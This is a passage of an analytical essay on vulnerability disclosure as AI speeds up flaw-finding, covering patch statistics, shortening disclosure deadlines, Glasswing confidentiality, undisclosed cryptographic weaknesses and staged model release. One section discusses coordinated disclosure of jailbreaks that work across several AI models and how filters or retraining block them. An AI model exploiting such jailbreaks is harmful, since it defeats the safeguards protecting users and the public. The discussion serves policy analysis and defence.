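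### What happened to the reported flaws

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed, out of those the firms reviewed | 1,726 of 1,900 | 6,009 of 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of reports) | 3,635 (71%) |
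| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but both totals include reports that Anthropic had only just sent, so neither percentage is a success rate. A burst of new reports would lower the percentage even if maintainers worked just as fast. To measure how quickly they fix flaws, one would need to follow the reports from a single month and count how many had a patch after 90 days.

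By 2 November, every report in the May total was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches Anthropic knew of fixed flaws from that group, they covered at most about 39% of it. Most of those reports had therefore gone well past 90 days without a known patch.

Some of the reports were false alarms or duplicates, and maintainers sometimes decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing. They may also fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to find the patch itself and may miss it. The 61% figure therefore doesn't mean that maintainers ignored that share of real, dangerous flaws. On the other hand, a patch counts as soon as the maintainers release it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

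Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average presumably covers only finished patches, which would leave out the slow cases.

Companies that fix their own code seem to move faster than open-source projects. Anthropic says business customers used one of its other models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributes the difference largely to open source's reliance on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison is loose because the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix, but it is consistent with the complaint that maintainers lack time.

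The 90-day deadline also starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so it doesn't limit the wait before that. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. Some of the remaining 4,147 will be duplicates or bugs that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says that many real flaws are waiting because it and its partners lack capacity.

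In June, Garrity estimated that working through all the candidates at the pace of the first 60 days would take about 2.4 years. Over roughly the next five months, about 15,000 candidates and 3,500 reports were added. The backlog has clearly not shrunk, though many candidates may be false alarms and the November figures cover more Claude models than the May ones.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw

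A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the fault was, and a skilled reader can often work out what was wrong. With open-source software, the change may be visible before most users have been offered the update. Attackers can then use it to locate the flaw, whatever the finder publishes.

Working out how to exploit a flaw from its patch used to take skill and time, so it was useful to withhold the technical details for a few weeks. AI has weakened that protection. In *Policy and Disclosure*, which announced new rules for Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) argues that defenders should now assume attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears. She calls this a "reasonable, though imperfect" model and gives no measurements of how long attackers take. The assumption is plausible, given that Mythos Preview could write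 exploits for known Linux flaws, but it describes what capable attackers can do, and many attackers are less capable or less interested.

Project Zero used to allow vendors up to 30 extra days for users to install a patch. It dropped this extension in November 2026, partly because the delay could give users a false sense of secrecy. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, users have 43 days to install it before Project Zero publishes the details. If the patch arrives on day 90, Project Zero publishes them the same day.

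Anthropic will still wait after a patch before publishing, but it is shortening the delay to 30 days. It can publish sooner if that would help defenders stop attacks. If Silvanovich is right about attackers, the delay mainly keeps information from defenders, who could use it to decide which updates are urgent or to check whether someone has already broken in. The delay still makes some sense for products whose owners have to install updates by hand, such as firewalls, because it may hold off attackers who can't work from the patch alone.

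### The move to shorter deadlines

The two organisations announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other.

| Policy | Deadline after the report | Extra wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
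| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days |

Both argue that other people are now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but doesn't give the rate. Garrity found some evidence of rediscovery in Anthropic's ledger, where several patches appeared to predate the company's reports. In one case, a group called AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These finders were defenders, but attackers can use similar tools.

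Anthropic adds that models can now help write fixes. This shortens only part of the work, since somebody still has to test the patch and get it to users. Anthropic expects some repairs to take longer, such as those that affect critical infrastructure or require a change to an internet standard, and will agree a separate timetable for them.

Vendors consulted by Project Zero warned that an immediate cut to the deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their procedures. They said it could also lead companies to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, or to give up on a deadline they could not meet. Silvanovich took these objections seriously enough to phase in the change over more than a year. Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws drops from 90 days to 30 in one step, even though many of the people who must meet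 it are volunteers.

The policies also treat severity differently. Silvanovich gives every flaw the same deadline because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives maintainers less time for the worst flaws. It is unclear whether this is right, because a severe flaw does more harm both if attackers find it during the wait and if Anthropic publishes it before a fix. The shorter deadline makes sense only if maintainers can fix serious flaws faster by prioritizing them.

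Fewer flaws may get the 30-day deadline than Claude's ratings suggest. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when they disagree about severity, and in Garrity's later comparison, maintainers put far fewer flaws in the two most serious categories than Claude did. The new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz noted that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to those.

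Faster publication is only safe if the people who install patches also work faster. According to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026), the European Central Bank told banks in May 2026 to fix flaws faster because of AI. US regulators had set no formal expectations.

### The dispute over confidentiality in Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The programme's agreements originally limited what these organisations could tell others about their findings. A hospital that found a flaw in widely used software might therefore have been unable to warn a smaller hospital that ran the same software.

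Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, made that objection in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter, which his office published in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), described a non-disclosure agreement that barred participants from sharing critical flaws with any other organisation. Gottheimer wanted participants to be free to warn trusted organisations, with some vetting, and asked OpenAI and other developers to follow the same rule.

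Anthropic disputed part of this. A spokesperson told Reuters that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had themselves asked for confidentiality because they feared that attackers would target them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). The two accounts differ over who wanted confidentiality, but they are otherwise mostly compatible, because a confidentiality clause in a broader contract can restrict people just as much as a separate agreement.

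Under the revised terms, partners may share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, provided they follow responsible-disclosure norms. The timing makes it doubtful that the change was a response to Gottheimer's letter, as his office presented it. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* dates the letter to Monday 18 May, but Babu reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Gottheimer may have raised the matter privately, and there was also other pressure. On 13 May he and 34 other House members had asked the White House's cyber director to identify contractual restrictions that slowed the sharing of sensitive results.

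It is less clear what financial supervisors objected to. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that regulators had been pressing "in private" for findings to circulate more widely, but it named no regulator who had said so. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body he chairs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. His public complaint on 29 May, quoted in Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, was that British banks lacked access to the model. Better terms for sharing findings would not have given them that access.

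I think Anthropic was right to loosen the rule, though the original made sense in some cases. A bank has good reason to keep a flaw in its own payment system secret until it fixes it. That reason is much weaker for a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, because the partner's secrecy leaves the others exposed. Still, telling all of them before a patch exists makes a leak likely, so the partner should normally tell the software's maintainer first. The new terms allow this but don't require it, and smaller organisations still depend on a partner choosing to warn them.

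In a letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), the House members asked the government for a framework to decide what to publish, what to give only to affected vendors or vetted defenders, and what to keep in government channels. They also warned that a public list of the most critical software could become "a target map for adversaries".

### Flaws in AI models

Coordinated disclosure is harder when the flaw is in an AI model. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. Each company can block the exact wording, but a small variation may still work, and a more general fix may require retraining. If any of the models is open-weight, the flaw may never be fixed everywhere, so the researcher may never be able to publish everything safely.

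Unlike the maker of ordinary software, a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for all its users at once, without waiting for them to install anything or giving attackers a patch to study. A short deadline is therefore reasonable for a jailbreak that affects only such a model and that a filter can stop. If the jailbreak also works on open-weight models, waiting lets companies protect their hosted services but does little for the copies already in circulation.

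The researcher must also decide whom to tell. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early proposal, argued that developers needed a process for telling each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller system for outside researchers. Researchers would use standard report forms and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies could reproduce and sort reports more easily. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected.

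Existing programmes don't always cover such flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* applies to technical flaws in its websites, applications and other systems. It excludes jailbreaks and problems with what the company's models write, which researchers report to a separate address. A report sent there doesn't reach the other four companies in the example. Liu and colleagues likewise had to contact all ten AI search services themselves.

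Cooperation has gone further for ordinary software. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared response team with a single disclosure process for critical open-source projects. Its roughly 20 founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). These companies have agreed to a common channel for flaws in other people's software, like the one Longpre and colleagues wanted for flaws in AI models. For the models, the US government has published a voluntary playbook for sharing information.

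A common channel would still need a rule for flaws that nobody can fix. The companies could have a few weeks to add filters and warn the businesses that use their models. The researcher would then publish a general description but withhold the working prompts. Waiting longer would make sense only if somebody were still working on a defence.

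## Announcing a danger without describing it

A publisher can also announce that a weakness exists without revealing how it works or even which systems have it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this on 5 December 2026 with weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secret and lets websites prove their identity. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a different cryptographic attack in full. Google DeepMind had announced two others in early November and named the system they affect.

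### What the AI models found

Anthropic's papers of 30 November concern lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the grid point nearest to a given spot can be extremely hard. Post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, relies largely on such problems. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved two lattice systems for general use, ML-KEM for agreeing secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them efficient but might also help an attacker.

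An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. One example of such growth is n^(log₂ n), where n is the problem size. For n = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^301 for an exponential attack that takes 2^n steps. The actual algorithm still requires far too much computation to be practical. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that it matters little in practice without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

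The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Anthropic had the proofs checked by Lean, a program that verifies every step. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post about earlier findings, warns that such proofs are highly sensitive to the theorem's wording. Lean's check settles whether a theorem is true, but people still had to judge what it meant for real systems. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, expected the attack to improve, and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum systems.

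Google DeepMind's findings concern RSA, an older system that probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents guided by human experts found both weaknesses within weeks. One gets past older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Anyone still using 1024-bit keys can switch to longer ones; US National Security Agency guidance recommends at least 3,072 bits and tolerates 2,048 for some old systems. Because the announcement named the system and the key length, users could tell what to replace whether or not they understood the attack.

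The announcement of 5 December was much vaguer. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, independently of the other's, that some of the cryptography now used online is flawed. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and are not "an immediate threat to the public". The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery.

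### Why the companies handled them differently

The most likely explanation is that people already depend on the cryptography in the December finding. Nobody can run the lattice attack, so publishing it gave criminals nothing to use, at least for now. Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) fits the same pattern. It described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering but had not adopted. Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it in July. The designers then withdrew the scheme, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), and no working system had to change.

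Full publication also lets others find mistakes. On 6 August, the Amazon cryptographer Daniel Simon posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. Nine days later, Bernstein (2026) reported that three researchers had a computer-checked proof that the amount of computation the algorithm needs grows exponentially. If Simon had announced only that he had such an algorithm, nobody could have refuted him, and people might have started abandoning sound cryptographic systems.

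The December claim has had some outside scrutiny, though not of that kind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid". His word is better evidence than the companies' own, but he did not explain how anyone had checked the discovery.

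The companies could in principle prove more without publishing the method. A cryptographer who can break a signature scheme can forge a signature for a public test key, and anyone can verify the forgery. But the forgery would reveal which scheme is broken, and the demonstration only works if the attack is practical to run.

### Which decisions the companies' reasons support

The joint statement mainly defends the research. The companies say they test models to learn what they can do with cryptography before releasing them. They add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Not all of these reasons support announcing the result, and one supports publishing more than the companies did.

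Giving defenders time justifies the research only if they hear about the result. It is also the best reason for announcing publicly that a weakness exists. Vendors can't patch a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic system, so every organisation that uses the system has to replace it, which can take years. Some data is at risk even before an attack is practical, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. But defenders can start replacing the system without knowing the method of attack, so this reason does not support publishing the method.

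The argument about earning trust supports research and, in most cases, full publication. A system that survives a hundred secret attacks earns trust only from the people who know about them. The lattice papers fit this argument well, since outsiders can see both the attack and how far it falls short. The December finding fits it badly, because users have less reason to trust a system that failed a test but can't adjust their trust without knowing which system it was.

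The claim about adversaries is plausible, and there is some evidence that separate groups can quickly make the same discovery. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes two groups that had proved the same result with AI's help, and learned of the overlap when a doctoral student heard about both proofs in one afternoon. Anthropic and OpenAI also made their December discoveries separately, although they did not say they had found the same weakness. All of these researchers were working in the open or had some of the best models, so their speed is weaker evidence of how quickly a foreign intelligence agency with weaker models could do the same.

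Rapid rediscovery is a reason to warn people quickly, and it limits how long withholding the method will help. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. A year of secrecy would be very useful to them, but much less so to organisations in Britain, where official guidance allows until the start of 2031 to finish the most important work.

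Withholding the timelines is harder to assess. A rival could use them to estimate roughly how capable a model has to be and how long the search takes. But the public could also use them to check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" and to see how long the government waited to warn anyone. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private discussions had been going on since the summer. An approximate date, such as the month of the first report to the government, would probably have let the public check the claim while giving attackers little help.

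### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a halt, with any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and says it is unclear whether every company had agreed. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the request came from another part of the administration or the NSA does not consider such limits a pause.

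A serious argument for pausing the research is that even unpublished results can do harm if someone steals them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried about theft by China. He also writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, continued work might turn a theoretical attack that needs enormous computing power into one that needs far less and that a spy could copy. The companies responded by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models, and adding safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks.

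Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and prepare, and she welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But she argues that cryptography is strong largely because of decades of open inquiry and independent review, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Fortune disclosed beside her article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

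Her distinction is sound, and the companies cited her in their statement. But her argument is a better reason to keep looking for weaknesses than to keep improving an attack on a weakness that defenders already plan to remove. Showing that an attack needs fewer resources does help defenders judge how urgently they must act, but they had already been told to hurry in the warning of 2 December.

Her argument also supports the companies less than their citation suggests. Open inquiry and independent review can't strengthen cryptography if the results stay secret, and the joint statement sets no date for publishing the methods. Anthropic normally commits to a deadline for ordinary software flaws. A fixed deadline would be risky here because replacement takes so long, but the companies could have promised to reconsider each year.

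### How a bare announcement guides attackers

Knowing that an attack exists helps someone decide whether to look for it, which is what Bostrom means by an idea hazard. To use invented figures, suppose a search would cost a hostile agency $50 million and success would be worth $1 billion. If the agency thinks it has a 2% chance of success, the search is worth $20 million on average and is a bad investment. If an announcement raises its estimate to 30%, the search is worth $300 million. Any estimate above 5% would justify the search. The agency also has more reason to persist after early failures, since it knows that somebody else succeeded.

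A bare announcement is unusually useful in cryptography because a complete attack is easy to recognise. If a model proposes a way to recover secret keys, the agency can try it on a key of its own. It can find which of a thousand proposals works without a published proof, provided the attack doesn't take too much computation to test.

An announcement helps attackers most when it also reveals where to look, and defensive advice can do that. On 2 December, the NSA told operators to check their systems for a list of algorithms. Today's web relies on both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), published the same day, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noted that the list included elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size but not RSA or a larger curve, P-384. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or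 significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers, and the NSA had mentioned no such advance.

Hurst (2026) was not convinced. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, he pointed out that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without any discovery. But more clues followed. On 3 December, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a 256-bit curve. Certificate authorities are the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. In *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, Martin (2026) noted that Google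 did not explain why it had singled out that curve. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean merely that it is weaker than it should be.

These clues, which took about two days to appear, give an attacker a much shorter list than "some cryptography currently in use", though they don't confirm which system is affected. Google and the NSA could hardly have avoided giving them, because people can't replace a weak algorithm unless somebody tells them which one.

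### Warnings that named no algorithm

The official warnings differed in urgency as well as detail.

| Source | Date | Message |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, to owners of national security systems | 2 December | Speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately |
| NSA and two other US bodies, to the public | 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2–3 December | No immediate threat; keep to the existing timetable |
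| NIST | 3 December | Speed up aggressively; a revised schedule for retiring older systems will follow |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | No immediate threat; both companies are bringing forward their own moves |

The two American messages of 2 December are less contradictory than they seem. In its notice to owners of national security systems, the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". These owners have secrets to protect for decades, as Bellovin pointed out in SMBlog, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may still be serious for them. In the other message, the NSA and its partners described the present danger to everyone. Valsorda suggested that an attack might be barely practical at first, threatening a few targets before it became widespread. But the agencies published no such explanation, so an ordinary hospital or bank had to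 guess which message applied to it.

Matthew Garrett, a security developer, wrote that readers had taken the NSA's guidance to mean anything from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine" (Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose. Their title comes from an American official, who also said that people didn't have to hoard food. The warning did not cause all of this, since rumours about AI and encryption were already spreading the week before, and the lattice papers added to the confusion.

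Alarm can do practical harm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a rushed upgrade without the planning and testing that went into correcting how computers stored dates before the year 2000. Replacing cryptography in a hurry can take important systems offline. Vague warnings can also lead people to choose the wrong temporary measure. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the NSA's guidance allowed long RSA keys as a stopgap. An administrator who could not yet install a post-quantum system could not tell whether switching to RSA would help.

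The agencies had a reasonable case for withholding the algorithm's name. Attackers would have known exactly where to search, and the long-term advice is the same whichever system is weak. But once the NSA had published its list and Google had named P-256, silence probably kept little from a competent attacker and more from administrators with no cryptographer to interpret the clues. If the 256-bit curves are the problem, the agencies should probably have named them on 2 December and said roughly what an attack would cost, while still withholding the method. If the problem lies elsewhere, a short denial would have kept people from replacing the wrong thing first.

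## Publishing the analysis while restricting the model

A developer can publish an analysis of a model's dangers while limiting who can use the model or delaying its release. OpenAI did this with the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. This approach works only if the analysis is much less useful to an attacker than the model, and if the model is hard to copy.

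### Staged release and structured access

In a staged release, a developer releases larger versions of a model over time, or gives more groups access to it, and studies the effects between steps. If people misuse an early version, the developer can hold back the next one. But it can't recall a version that people have already downloaded, and delaying a release loses its value once somebody else publishes an equivalent model. A leak can also end the delay. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as an online service, but the trained model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

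Structured access means letting people use a model under the developer's controls without giving them the model itself. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) points out that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, so developers can share the tool without the file. They need to set rules about who may use the model and for what, and stop users from getting around those rules by retraining or copying the model. Both are easiest when the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then monitor use, block people who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

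Shevlane thinks that publishing a model with something missing is a poor substitute for structured access. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would be offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of it. He doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access either, because OpenAI controlled only which versions people could download. A smaller model is worse at all tasks, not just at writing propaganda.

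Structured access has limits too. It can't stop a rival from building a similar model, and it relies on the developer recognising harmful use. Harmful use is difficult to recognise in computer security, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs on a topic, an impressive ability at the time. The announcement included samples, a technical paper and a list of possible misuses, such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI trained four versions of the model but at first released only the smallest.

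| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions; the two larger models, with selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | A report on the process and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting the model's text |

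OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It admitted that it was unsure whether withholding the model was right, and that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also expected AI researchers to need rules about publication eventually, and wanted to provide a test case. OpenAI did not announce its staged release policy until May, three months after it first withheld the model.

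Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 during the delay. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study had judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist presumably would. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin how well software could detect its text.

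Detection proved difficult. OpenAI's own program caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a practical system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It will flag 9,500 AI posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human.

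By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse. *GPT-2 1.5B release* also cites a second Cornell survey, in which people rated the text's credibility out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. The small increase at the last step made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But comparing a model only with the previous release can hide a larger cumulative increase, which here was 0.84 points over the last two steps, compared with 0.19 for the last step alone.

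### The people who copied GPT-2

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size version. The delay lasted partly because some developers deliberately followed OpenAI's example, including Hugging Face and the makers of the fake-news generator Grover, who held back their larger models.

One of them was Connor Leahy, a student who announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it on 1 July. He had trained it on computers that Google provided free, and had spent about €600 to €800 on other computing. He explained his reasons at length and asked readers to change his mind. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that quotes his posts, an hour with three OpenAI researchers made him reconsider some points but did not persuade him. He decided not to publish after talking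 to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, an AI safety research institute.

Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. But he now thought somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. Withholding his copy was mostly symbolic, since it had turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. In *Addendum*, he suggested the copy could still save somebody time in building a better one.

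After the August release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues did not wait for the full-size GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they published a copy that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. The two lead authors were master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. They valued the computing at about $50,000 and argued that many other people could do the same. They also thought that defenders needed such models to detect fake text. Much of their code came from Grover, whose developers had thus made GPT-2 easier to copy while withholding their own largest model.

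Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, had also criticised the staged release because the work was "very easily replicable", though she thought the release might set a useful precedent. Her objection is hard to dispute as far as preventing misuse goes, because a determined propagandist with $50,000 could replicate the model instead of waiting for OpenAI to release it. It is a weaker objection to OpenAI's more modest aim of gaining a few months for discussion, which the staged release largely achieved.

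### From withholding to safeguards

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how developers came to test models, add safeguards and then release them, rather than routinely releasing the same model in growing sizes. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers in 2020, partly for commercial reasons. It banned some uses, such as spam, and judged others, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Meta was more open and let people download its LLaMA models.

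The term "staged release" has also become vaguer. *Staged release*, another LessWrong post, says that it now usually means giving a model to a few users first or switching off some of its features. The author doubts that this is worth much when a new model is only slightly better than existing ones, or when the developer is already good at testing for dangers and monitoring use, unless even a small improvement could make catastrophic misuse possible. Mythos Preview was a stronger candidate for caution than most releases because its hacking ability had improved greatly.

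### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues compared it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, using flaws that Mozilla had already patched in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. They don't give the exact number of attempts for either model, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

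The model also helped people who lacked the skill to attack software themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning rather than specific training, and the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. It would have been difficult to remove the dangerous skill without losing the useful one, so it made sense to restrict access to the model.

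Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave 11 launch partners access to Mythos Preview. They were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to release similar models once it had better safeguards, which it would first try on a less dangerous model.

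Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared it to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now an important defensive tool. The researchers warned that attackers could gain the advantage at first, and that the transition "may be tumultuous" even if developers release their models carefully. They wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

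The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but not conclusive. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a person still has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview can also write the exploit, which removes much of the work that used to hold attackers back.

### How Anthropic widened access

In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, for a total of roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. But on 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

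As a safeguard, Fable 5 hands requests that look high-risk to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Glasswing members could switch to it from Mythos Preview.

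The two June announcements are hard to reconcile, but a later one offers a possible explanation. Anthropic had said safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, because security work can be helpful or destructive. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its public models as conservative and said they block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic may therefore have made them strong enough by giving up precision. That protects people from many attacks, but a small company checking its own website may find the model unhelpful.

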